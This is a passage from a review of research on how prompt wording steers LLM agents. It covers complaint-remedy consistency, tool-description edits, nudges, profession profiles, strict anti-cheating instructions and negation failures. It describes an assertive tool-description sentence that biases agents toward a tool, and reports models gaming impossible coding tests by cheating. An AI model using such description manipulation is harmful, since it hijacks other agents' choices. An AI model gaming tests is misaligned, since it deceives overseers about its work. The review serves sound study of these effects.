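An agent also reads text that the operator didn't write. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) kept the instructions fixed and varied the customer's wording. Two models rewrote 1,000 real complaints about US financial firms in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social class. The models were told to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a system that returns a probability for each option, then chose between no action, a remedy without money, and a payment.

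On average, the style of a complaint barely affected the remedy. Complaints in the style of older, college-educated or better-off writers got slightly more generous remedies, but payment rates never differed between groups by more than half a percentage point. Changing the facts had a much larger effect. Priest had a model edit complaints either to add a documented bank error or to make the problem look like the customer's own fault. The difference in outcomes between those two edits was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini.

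Individual decisions were less stable than these averages suggest. Two versions of the same complaint, written in different styles, led to different payment decisions 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and about 3% with Jev. These percentages are low partly because payments are rare. GPT-4o-mini awarded payment in 8.6% of cases. If it had done so at random at that rate, two versions would have disagreed about 16% of the time, roughly four times as often as they did. For 14.6% of complaints, the 36 styles didn't all lead to the same payment decision.

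Wording doesn't explain all of this disagreement. When Priest gave GPT-4o-mini identical texts a second time, it chose a different remedy in 2.8% of cases, though that figure includes changes that didn't involve a payment. Some rewrites also altered the facts. One auditing model found an important change in 3.3% of the rewrites, and another found one in 11.7%. In the audited complaints, excluding the rewrites that failed the check lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement only from 5.0% to 4.7%, so altered facts probably explain little of it.

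Priest then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social-class gap by 87%, and the system kept nearly all its sensitivity to facts. A smaller check with fresh decisions on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm the reductions. With Jev, the same step reversed the age and education gaps and left them almost as large as before.

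Standardising the style didn't clearly make individual decisions more stable. Standardising is itself a form of paraphrasing, so two versions of a complaint may still come out worded differently. Priest also tried three standard styles with a majority vote, which triples the cost. With the vote, the disagreement in GPT-4o-mini's payment decisions fell only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. A shop that standardised claims for its refund agent might treat groups of customers more equally, but it couldn't promise a customer the same answer however they phrased the claim.

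### Which of these shifts have a direction?

The largest shifts are repeatable, but nobody has shown that their direction can be predicted. Llama's violation rate depends on the company's name, yet an operator couldn't have predicted from the names that Phoenix would lead to more crime than Meridian. The two rewordings in *Read and Ignore* moved Qwen's rate in opposite directions. An operator can find such shifts by testing, but can't use them to predict the effect of the next edit.

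The effect of prompt length varied by model. In *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, the Aithos Foundation tested 200 versions of the insider-trading scenario, from much shorter to much longer than the original, with 100 runs each. Llama 3.3 broke the law in about 1% of runs on much shorter versions and in over 85% on the original. Llama 2's violation rate rose with length and stayed high, while Claude Haiku 3's was highest near the original length and lower for shorter and longer versions. Claude Sonnet 4 never broke the law. Even for Llama 3.3, length may not be the cause, because a much shorter version has to leave something out, possibly some of the pressure to trade.

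*In other words*, a small project from mid-2026, searched more widely for edits that shift models' behavior in a consistent direction. It applied 26 kinds of variation, from typos to changes of tone, to user prompts in tests of honesty, persuasion and flattery on 14 models. In the flattery test, nearly all the models varied more between wordings than between reruns. The only kind of edit with a consistent direction across models was presenting the situation as hypothetical, which made them more flattering, but this arguably changes the request as well as its wording. The project used two or three base prompts per test and four runs per variation, so it could easily have missed weaker patterns.

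Some of the added instructions are better candidates for a systematic effect. The tractor instructions raised the kill rate in both of the models that changed most, and DeepSeek's prompt made four models more generous. But each result comes from one block of text in one game, and neither team predicted the effect and then tested that prediction on new prompts.

After finding the style gaps in 2,000 complaints, Priest registered predictions about their direction and tested them once on 1,000 new complaints. Nine of the twelve predictions held, so the direction of these shifts is predictable, at least for the systems in the study. The shifts are also tiny, changing the rate of payments by half a percentage point or less. None of these experiments tested assertive phrases in tool descriptions, which are a more promising place to look for shifts that are both large and predictable.

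## Which wordings push an agent's choices in a predictable direction?

Adding one assertive sentence to a tool's description makes language models choose that tool far more often. In the main experiment on this, all ten models shifted toward the tool. Agents also fairly reliably favor options that are preselected or have good customer ratings. Other additions, such as a famous company's name, have a strong effect on some models and none on others. A long description of the agent's profession didn't make its answers more accurate in the one model tested.

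### Two identical tools

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a tool's description matters when nothing else differs. The researchers took cases from a public benchmark of tool use, each with a user's request and one tool that could meet it. They added a second tool to each case that did the same thing and took the same arguments. One tool's name ended in 1 and the other's in 2, but the names were otherwise the same. The researchers edited one of the two descriptions and ran every case twice, once with the edited tool listed first and once with it second.

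A model could call either tool or both. A tool's score was the share of cases in which the model called it with correct arguments and never with wrong ones. If the edit had no effect, the model would have used the two tools equally often across both orders.

The most effective single edit was a sentence that combined a claim with an instruction. It called the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and said it "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 78.3% of the 516 cases and the original in 10.5%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used the edited tool in 66.9% and the original in 8.5%.

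Each half of the sentence also favoured the edited tool when used alone. The instruction gave it an advantage of 3.0 to 1 in GPT-4.1 and 2.0 to 1 in Qwen, and the claim gave it 4.4 to 1 and 3.2 to 1. All six assertive phrasings the team tried favoured the edited tool in both models, though the size of the advantage depended a good deal on the phrasing.

The team then tested the sentence on eight more models and added 400 cases from another part of the benchmark. Because they had chosen the sentence for its effect on the first two models, this comes close to the test that a directional shift requires. Averaged over all ten models, the edited tool scored 81.8% and the original 7.3%. The reasoning model o4-mini never used the original correctly. Even with ToolACE-2-8B, a small open model, the edited tool scored 65.1% and the original 18.9%. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and seven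 have only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

This may not be an error. A model that calls a tool after being told to call it whenever possible is following an instruction, and the claim that the tool is effective is the only evidence the model has about which tool is better. The choice did no harm because the tools were identical, and the experiment doesn't show that the sentence would make a model pick a worse tool.

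Faghih and colleagues warn that nothing ties a tool's description to what the tool does. Suppose the crockery shop's agent can refund a customer or send a replacement, and the programmer who wrote the replacement tool described it as the most effective way to settle a complaint. The shop should expect more replacements, although nobody there chose that policy. It is hard to say how many more, because a refund and a replacement differ in ways that the experiment's tools did not.

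### Edits that affect only some models

Most of the other edits had smaller effects, and several worked on only one of the first two models. The table shows how many times each model used the edited tool for each time it used the original, so 1.00 means no preference.

| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "This function is maintained." | 4.80 | 1.04 |
| Adding "This function is actively maintained." | 4.28 | 1.76 |
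| Adding "Developed by Google." | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| Adding "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide." | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Making it longer | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Adding an example of how to use the tool | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Rewriting it in a casual tone | 1.09 | 0.95 |

Describing a tool as "actively maintained" made both models choose it more often, though the effect was much larger for GPT-4.1. The word "maintained" alone was enough to shift GPT-4.1's choices but had almost no effect on Qwen's. Endorsements from famous names also affected GPT-4.1 more. Across 14 companies and technology figures, GPT-4.1 always used the endorsed tool more, by 9% to 44%, while Qwen's usage stayed within 6% of even.

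GPT-4.1 seems to have responded more to the presence of a popularity claim than to the number of users claimed. It preferred a tool with 10,000 users by 1.25 to 1 and one with ten million by 1.27 to 1, even though the second number is a thousand times as large.

In the ten-model test, o4-mini chose a tool 76.0% of the time when its description included "Trusted by OpenAI" and 8.8% of the time when it didn't. The phrase made no difference in ToolACE-2-8B. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify such biases. But OpenAI made o4-mini, and this part of the study used no other company's name, so the model might favour its own developer.

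The separate effects of edits don't always predict their combined effect. When the team put six of the edits into one description, the edited tool's advantage rose to 12 to 1 in GPT-4.1 and 11 to 1 in Qwen. In o4-mini, the combined description won by only 45.4% to 37.8%, although the assertive sentence alone had won by 87.2% to 0.0%. The combined version also moved that sentence from the end of the description to the beginning, which may be part of the reason.

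### Why the order of the tools has to be balanced

The team ran each case in both orders because models prefer whichever tool comes first. When two tools and their descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen used the first in 76.7% and never used the second. If the team had always listed the edited tool first, an edit with no effect would have appeared to give it a nearly six-to-one advantage with GPT-4.1.

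Averaging over both orders removes this bias. Let m be the average use of a tool without any edit, a the advantage of coming first, and e the effect of the edit. If these effects add, a model uses the edited tool at a rate of m + a + e when that tool is listed first and m − a + e when it is listed second. The average of the two rates is m + e, which doesn't depend on a. For GPT-4.1, m is about 47% and a is about 33 points.

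The average can still mislead an operator, whose agent sees the tools in one fixed order, because the assertive sentence's effect can depend heavily on the tool's position. Without any edit, Qwen used the first tool whenever it called one correctly, so editing that tool could hardly raise its use. With the assertive sentence, the edited tool averaged 66.9% across the two positions. It can't have scored much above 77% in first place, so it must have scored at least about 57% in second place, where an unedited tool scored zero.

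Few reviewers would question reordering a list of tools, but it shifts these two models' choices in a predictable direction. The small emotion classifier described earlier also favoured the first of its options. An operator can easily check for the effect by reversing the list and rerunning the same cases.

### Defaults, suggestions and highlights

In psychology, a nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people's choices without removing any option. Nudges are useful for studying directional shifts because decades of research on people provide a prediction for each one. Researchers at MIT and Dartmouth gave 14 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, a game for which they already had data from human players (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*).

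The player sees a table with a row for each kind of prize and a column for each basket. Each cell holds the number of prizes of that kind in that basket, but the cells start hidden, and revealing one usually deducts two points. Each kind of prize is worth a certain number of points, and a basket's value is the total for all the prizes in it. The player's score is the value of the chosen basket minus the deductions. A good player reveals a few cells in the rows with valuable prizes and then chooses a basket.

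In half of one set of games, the software offered the player a default basket, which they could accept or decline. The default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value, so it was often a good choice but not always the best. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% of the time with it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the default every time. Five stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, didn't differ significantly from people.

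Suggestions had less consistent effects. The software picked a basket at random and recommended it, revealing one of that basket's best cells for free. When the suggestion came at the start, people followed it 35% of the time, and eight of the models followed it significantly more often. When it came after the player's first choice, people followed it 25% of the time and many models 42% to 77% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed these later suggestions only 13% of the time, and o3 Mini 7%. The suggestion was equally good at either moment. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) found that models switched to late suggestions even when these were worse than the basket they had already chosen.

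For highlighting, the software deducted one point instead of three for each cell revealed in one randomly chosen row. That row is the right place to start if it holds the most valuable prize. When it didn't, people started there 57% of the time, GPT-4o 83% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro every time. Highlighting is the least relevant of the three to wording, because a smaller deduction is a real reason to look somewhere.

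A tester who looked only at scores would have missed much of this. In games with a default, nearly all the models scored 175 to 179 points and people scored 175, because accepting the default blindly usually earns a good score. From those games alone, the tester would have concluded that the models played as well as people. In games with random suggestions, most models scored 137 to 166 points, while people scored at least 171.

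More reasoning reduced the effect of defaults. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting. At the medium setting, it accepted the default less often than people did, but each game cost about 100 times as much. Asking models to think step by step, or showing them games played by people, didn't remove the excess sensitivity.

### Agents that shop on a website

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a more realistic task. The agents used a web browser to buy six groceries from a simulated shop, choosing between two products each time. In some runs, the shop had preselected one product; in others, it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6,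 made 21,600 choices in total.

The nudges favoured each product in half of the runs, so a model unaffected by them would have chosen the favoured product 50% of the time. With reasoning switched off, agents chose the preselected product about 92% of the time and the highly rated one about 96%. With reasoning set high, the figures were 86% and 98%. Both nudges shifted choices in the predicted direction in all six models.

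Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the influence on agents from defaults to social cues rather than protecting them. With reasoning, agents followed social cues only two percentage points more often. The odds rose by 71%, but small changes in a rate near 100% have a large effect on odds. Most of the rise came from the smaller models. GPT-5.4-mini went from 91% to 99%, while GPT-5.4 showed no increase. There is better evidence that reasoning weakens the effect of defaults, mainly in the larger models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, which is no better than chance.

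The user in this experiment asked for the agent's "preferred product" without giving any preferences, so the agents had little else to base a choice on. Choosing the product that other customers liked best is sensible when the user's tastes are unknown. The result shows that such cues determine the agents' choice when the instructions don't specify one, but not that agents would follow them over a user's request for the cheapest milk.

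This may also explain why reasoning appears to have opposite effects in the two studies. In the basket game, more reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to follow early suggestions, which were random. In the shop, it made agents slightly more likely to follow ratings, which usually carry some information. Both results would follow if reasoning helped a model judge how informative a cue is, though neither experiment tested that. Late suggestions fit this explanation less well. They were just as random, but GPT-5 followed only 13% of them at its two lowest reasoning settings, fewer than people did, and more reasoning didn't lower that rate.

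The defaults in these two experiments were part of the agent's surroundings, but operators also write defaults into prompts, for example by telling the agent to offer store credit unless the customer objects. Models that accept a preselected loaf of bread would probably follow such an instruction too, and the operator presumably wants them to. The problem is a default that nobody meant to set, as when the crockery shop's "approve only if" suggested refusing doubtful claims.

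### Long descriptions of a profession

Many system prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician." Some operators go much further and write a profile of how a member of the profession thinks and works. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested whether such profiles make an agent better at the profession's problems, using a public collection of 503 profiles with a median length of about 2,500 words.

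The model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 4,488 questions from nine sets of science problems under each of five system prompts. One was "You are a helpful assistant." The others were the opening sentence of the matching profile, the whole profile, a profile from an unrelated field, and a general guide to scientific rigour about as long as a typical profile. The answers were marked using fixed rules.

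The full profile changed average accuracy by −0.6 percentage points relative to the short prompt (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2), and it did no better than the profile of an unrelated profession. Its effects on length and cost were clearer. The model wrote 1.5 to 2.3 times as much, and each successful answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much.

On 60 harder problems, where the agent had to analyse biological data with software tools, agents with the bioinformatician profile did worse than those with the short prompt, solving 46.7% rather than 56.7% over three runs of each problem. The interval for the 10-point drop runs from 3.3 to 16.7 points, and the drops in the individual runs were 11.7, 18.3 and 0.0 points.

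The profile's length seems to be the main reason for the drop. Each attempt had a limit of 600,000 tokens and 35 minutes, and the software resent the whole system prompt at every step, so a 5,000-token profile would use a third of the token limit in 40 steps. Agents with the profile hit one of the limits in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 of 180 for the short prompt. Among first-round attempts that finished within the limits, both groups solved 88%. The prompt itself affects which attempts finish, so this comparison isn't quite fair, but it gives no sign that the profile made the agent reason worse. With higher limits, the drop might disappear.

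Service errors nearly made the profile look helpful on the largest set of questions. The provider's service returned an error for 27.9% of first attempts with the short prompt, but only 1.2% with the profile. Counting errors as wrong answers would have given the profile a 17.6-point advantage. The unrelated profile and the general guide would have had almost the same advantage, so expertise did not cause it. Without those two comparisons, a tester could easily have attributed the gain to the profile's scientific content.

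Kassis works for the company that made the profiles, so a finding against them is more credible than a favourable one would have been. However, the finding covers only one model and questions with a single checkable answer. A profile might still improve work that these questions don't measure, such as designing an experiment.

### Strict instructions

Telling an agent to be strict can have a very large effect. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. Each task had a written specification and a set of tests altered to contradict the specification or each other. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the specification implied 2. A program could pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate measures cheating.

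The team compared four versions of the instructions on 103 of these tasks. The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The second left out passing the tests. The third told the model to look for faulty tests and said that a correct program mattered more than passing them. The strictest told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and not to shape the code to pass. All four contained the same ban on modifying the tests.

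GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest version of the prompt to 1% with the strictest, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. The second version, which removed the demand to pass the tests, left both models above 85%. Telling the model what to do about a faulty test was more effective. The versions give different instructions rather than rewording the same ones. But they produced no significant difference in performance on ordinary tasks, so an operator who compared all four only on solvable problems would have missed the 91-point gap in GPT-5's cheating rate.

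The effect was much smaller on a second set of tasks, which involved repairing large existing programs. Moving from strict to looser instructions raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. With 349 tasks, Claude's rise could be due to chance. Letting the models end a task by flagging it for a human had a larger effect than strict instructions. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

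An instruction against cheating doesn't always reduce it. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rates at which two newer models cheated on impossible tasks with and without such an instruction. On coding tasks, the instruction lowered the rate from 37.5% to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and from 45.0% to 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. On tasks that used a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. A rise of that size could be chance unless the test had about 270 runs under each prompt, but it is still a reason to measure a strict instruction's effect on the specific model and task before relying on it.

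None of these experiments added a line urging the agent to take the initiative, and the results for strictness can't simply be reversed to predict its effect. The closest test used an instruction to call a tool "whenever possible", which made GPT-4.1 use that tool three times as often as an equivalent one. That result shows the wording can affect which of two equivalent actions an agent chooses, but not whether it can make an agent act when it would otherwise have waited.

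### The edits compared

The table covers the edits whose effects can be clearly predicted. An entry such as "50% to 92%" means the rate was 50% without the edit and 92% with it, while "against" compares two options in the same test.

| Edit | Direction | Size | Models tested | Did the direction hold across models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive sentence in a tool description | Towards that tool | 81.8% against 7.3% | Ten, from 2025 or earlier | Yes, in all ten |
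| "Actively maintained" in a tool description | Towards that tool | 61.8% against 30.5% | The same ten | Partly: strong in OpenAI's models, almost absent in ToolACE-2-8B |
| "Trusted by OpenAI" in a tool description | Towards that tool | 55.1% against 39.4% | The same ten | No: very strong in o4-mini, absent in ToolACE-2-8B |
| Listing a tool first | Towards the first tool | 80.2% against 13.6% in GPT-4.1; 76.7% against 0.0% in Qwen2.5-7B | Two, from 2025 or earlier | Yes, in both |
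| Offering a default basket | Towards the default | 51% to 88% in people; up to 100% in models | 14, up to GPT-5 | Broadly yes, but weaker with more reasoning |
| Suggesting a random basket | Usually towards it | Early: 35% of people followed, and eight models did so more often. Late: 25% of people, 7% to 77% of models' choices | The same 14 | No: two models followed late suggestions less than people did |
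| Preselecting a product | Towards that product | 50% to 92% without reasoning, 86% with it | Six, up to GPT-5.4 | Yes, but the effect vanished in Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning |
| Labelling a product as the best rated | Towards that product | 50% to 96% without reasoning, 98% with it | The same six | Yes, in all six |
| Long professional profile | No gain in accuracy; fewer tool-using problems solved within fixed limits | −0.6 points on questions; −10 points with tools | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Unknown, with only one model |
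| Strict instructions on faulty tests | Less cheating | 92% to 1% in GPT-5; over 85% to 33% in o3; 5 to 12 points on larger programs | GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes in these three, though the evidence for Claude is weak; a similar instruction may have backfired in Claude Opus 4.6 |

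## Why do prohibitions and vague rules fail in the same way each time?

A language model can process a prohibition correctly and still break it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and adds, "Do not use the word Paris." If the model processes the instruction correctly, the probability of "Paris" falls, but to comply, the model has to make some other word more likely than "Paris." If the probability of "Paris" falls only from 99% to 60%, the model will still output it in most runs.

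The instruction also puts the word "Paris" in the model's context. Operators do the same thing in system prompts. The line telling Claude to avoid "genuinely" and "honestly" has to name both words, and a shop that writes "do not offer store credit" mentions store credit even to an agent that would not have offered it. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), which studied prompts in software code, found at least one negative instruction in about 31% of them.

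### The pull of a forbidden word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how often a model says a forbidden word, and how this depends on how likely the word was without the prohibition. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 2,500 prompts with one natural answer each, such as "Spill the ___" (beans). Rana first measured P₀, the probability of that answer with no prohibition. P₀ includes the different ways of writing the word but not longer words, so "Paris" counts and "Parisian" doesn't. Rana then told the model not to use the word and drew 16 answers to each prompt.

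The model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers when P₀ was below 0.2, and in 44% when P₀ was 0.8 or more. A curve fitted to all 40,000 answers gives the probability of a violation as 1/(1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P₀)), or about 5% at P₀ = 0 and about 45% at P₀ = 1. Individual prompts varied widely around this average.

The prohibition in this task was harder to obey than most in a system prompt, because the model had to answer in one word and the only good answer was the forbidden word. A model told to avoid "honestly" can choose from many other words. The 44% figure is therefore a poor forecast for an ordinary ban, though it is reasonable to expect more violations where the model's habit is stronger.

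Rana also found that the model's most likely answer under the prohibition contained the forbidden word for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. In 40% of these failures, the prohibition had lowered the word's probability by more than ten percentage points, but not enough to keep it out of the answer. In 33%, it had made little difference, and in the other 27%, it had made the word more likely. It also made the word more likely in 13% of the successes, so naming a word is a risk but doesn't explain most failures.

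The model's attention to the forbidden word was a worse explanation for its failures. The model attended more to the forbidden word, such as "Paris", than to "do not" in 90% of failures, but it also did so in 93% of successes.

In Qwen2.5-7B, failures and successes looked alike until the last six of the model's 28 layers. Each layer uses attention to bring in information from elsewhere in the text, then a feed-forward network to add associations learned in training. In the last six layers, the feed-forward networks pushed towards the forbidden word and attention pushed against it. In failures, the feed-forward push was stronger and the attention push was weaker. Where P₀ was 0.8 or more, the prohibition cut the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Part of that gap exists by definition, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the word stays likely.

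Psychologists have found that people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a similar rebound in language models straight after an instruction not to mention something. The rebound was stronger when the text after the instruction was longer or rich in meaning. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a forbidden concept was usually easier to detect inside a model than one the prompt never mentioned, but harder to detect than one it mentioned without forbidding, so a ban partly works. The risk is greatest when the agent was unlikely to do the forbidden thing anyway. In Rana's data, 62 of the 1,004 prompts with P₀ below 0.2 still failed, and in those the ban had raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average.

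### Suppressing one answer and promoting another

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a correct answer to the second. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The team screened its questions for ambiguity, but some of these repeats may still be sensible guesses that the user had made a mistake, since few people ask what isn't the capital of Spain.

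The team then traced what happens inside four open models when negation works. In the example about Spain, the steps are roughly these:

1. The "not" changes how the model processes "the capital of", the words that give the kind of answer wanted. That change reaches the point where the model is about to answer.
2. The parts of the model that use "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid" become less active, so "Madrid" loses support.
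3. Other parts increase support for city names in general, so the answer is still a city.
4. A further set of parts promotes one favoured city, such as "Paris".

The fourth step is a weak point, because the model tends to favour the same replacement city whatever it has to exclude. When that city is also the original answer, the model is especially likely to repeat it. The second step can also be too weak. In one part of Gemma 3-12B, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when negation succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it, which fits Rana's finding about P₀.

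*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) studied six open models completing sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Adding the "not" moved the models' preference towards the right answer in 95% to 98% of cases. Yet the models preferred the right answer to the wrong one in only 45% to 58% of negated sentences, when guessing would give 50%. Attention in the middle and later layers restored the familiar association, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When the researchers switched off that attention, accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%.

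Zhou and colleagues also found both suppression and promotion, but in their account the model builds a meaning for the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". In Yoon and colleagues' account, the model mostly promotes a default answer. The tasks may explain the difference, since "not a gas" leaves a few alternatives and "not Madrid" leaves thousands. The findings also differ on which parts of the model cause the errors. Late attention suppressed the forbidden word in Rana's model but promoted the wrong answer in Zhou and colleagues' models. In all three studies, though, the "not" had often affected the models that answered wrongly, but too weakly. This also explains why the errors go in one direction, back towards what the model would have said without the rule.

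Further training can strengthen the correction. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B to shift further from an answer the more confident it had been in that answer. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on the type of question used in training, and from 47% to 85% on other types, with almost no loss of general ability. Most operators can't retrain the model they use, so they can only change the wording.

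### One rule in ten phrasings

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording matters when the rule and the marking stay the same. They gave models 100 short tasks that required replies of an exact word count, reworded the rule and ran each version three times. Software counted every word of the reply, so an opening such as "Here is your answer" could break the rule. The table gives results for eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. N is the required number of words.

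| Instruction | Type | Compliance | Change from the first row, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | Positive | 49.5% | |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | Complex negation | 50.1% | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | Avoidance | 46.9% | −2.6 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | Direct negation | 40.8% | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | Direct negation | 39.0% | −10.4 |
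| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | Exclusion | 36.9% | −12.2 |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | Avoidance | 34.0% | −15.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | Avoidance | 28.9% | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | Avoidance | 25.2% | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except N. | Exclusion | 18.7% | −30.5 |

Four of the rows come from a second round and show changes from the positive instruction's score in that round, 49.2%. The wording also affected how the models ranked, with Claude Opus 4.8 first under the positive instruction and fifth under "Use no word count except N."

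Misunderstanding can't fully explain the gaps, at least if the models read the sentences as people do. All five people who judged the instructions agreed that "no length other than N words" and the positive version both required exactly N words, but compliance with the negative version was still 12 points lower.

Negation can't fully explain these failures either. The double negative "Do not fail to" did no harm, while some positive sentences did worse than the first positive version. In a test of nine models, "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" lost 6.7 points, and "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" lost 18.2. Across all these tests, every instruction containing the phrase "exactly N words" stayed within seven points of the first positive version, while all the others lost more than eight. Zhan and colleagues didn't set out to test that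 pattern, so it may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that stating the target in its most familiar form matters more than leaving out the word "not".

The effect also depended on the rule. When models had to use a given keyword exactly once, compliance was 77% with the positive wording, 55% with direct negation and 44% with avoidance. Under the avoidance wording, models mostly failed by leaving the keyword out, which is the opposite of the white bear effect. They may have applied "avoid" to the keyword itself. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, compliance was 89%, 86% and 81%, in the same order. When the reply had to be pure JSON, a data format that software can read, the ranking reversed, with avoidance at 21%, direct negation at 16% and the positive wording at 13%.

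These instructions were in the user's message, with no system prompt, and the tasks needed answers of only a sentence or so. The results show that wording affects whether recent models follow a precise rule, but not how large the effect would be on an agent's actions.

### Rules that nobody can count

Many system prompts also contain rules about manner, such as "be warm but honest", which software can't easily check. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's conversations with its system prompt, rule by rule. The agent ran on GPT-4o in 2025 and helped young adults reflect on their careers over four days. It was used in two studies, which had different prompts. The researchers checked AI models against two human coders, then used the models to classify all 17,930 turns of conversation, 9,317 of them by the agent.

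| Behaviour | First prompt | Result | Second prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of reply | "Concise" | 3.8 sentences on average | One or two sentences | 2.3 on average; 72% within the limit |
| Advice | Encouraged | 20% of turns | Not mentioned | 8% of turns |
| Praise or reassurance | Don't overdo it | 84% of turns | Don't give it automatically | 52% of turns |
| Challenging the user | Not mentioned | 1.1% of turns | Requested, gently | 1.2% of turns |
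| Several questions in one turn | Forbidden | 39% of turns | No rule | 42% of turns |

The request to challenge people had no visible effect. Under the second prompt, 55% of participants completed the programme without ever being challenged. The human coders disagreed about challenges more than about any other behaviour, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it was clearly very low under both prompts.

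The result for praise is harder to judge. The second prompt told the agent not to "automatically validate everything the user says", but it set no limit, so nobody can say how much praise would break the rule. The agent praised people in half its turns, and an operator could argue that this complies because it isn't validating everything. Nepal and colleagues count it as a failure. They have some support, because the agent praised people about half the time whether they were exploring options, describing a problem or typing a few words, which does look automatic. But about 40% of the praise was only a brief "Great" or similar, and the total was well below the first study's 84%. The firmer wording may have helped, although the participants were also different.

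Nepal and colleagues conclude that every rule the agent followed could be checked, but they acknowledge that the agent didn't follow every checkable rule. The first prompt told the agent to ask one question at a time and to collect at least 15 responses per session. Both rules can be checked by counting, but the agent often broke the first, and only 7% of sessions met the second. Compliance with even the length limit fell from 82% in early turns to 62% after the fifteenth.

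The model's habits may explain the results just as well as checkability does. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as coding agents with 256 rules. To find the models' habits, the team ran tasks with the rule left out. All 12 models scored lower on rules that went against those habits than overall, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found a gap of 9.3 points between rules that went against a model's usual way of writing code and those that didn't. In the career study, GPT-4o evidently tended to praise rather than challenge, so the rules about manner were also the ones that went against its habits, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

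Harness-IF also counts against the idea that prohibitions are especially weak. Agents broke 20.8% of the rules that banned or capped something and 23.8% of those that required an action or a minimum. This three-point difference means little, because the two groups contained different rules rather than rewordings of the same ones, and an AI judge of limited reliability gave most of the verdicts. But if prohibitions were generally much harder to follow, agents should have broken them more often than requirements.

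Following a rule can also do harm. The career prompts told the agent to get people to settle on a goal, an obstacle and a plan, and it usually asked again when someone hesitated. Participants who received more of these requests ended the study with more doubts about their careers. The agent would have asked indecisive people more often anyway, so this doesn't prove that the requests caused the doubts. Praise, which the prompt discouraged, had no detectable link to any outcome.

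### Is positive phrasing shown to help?

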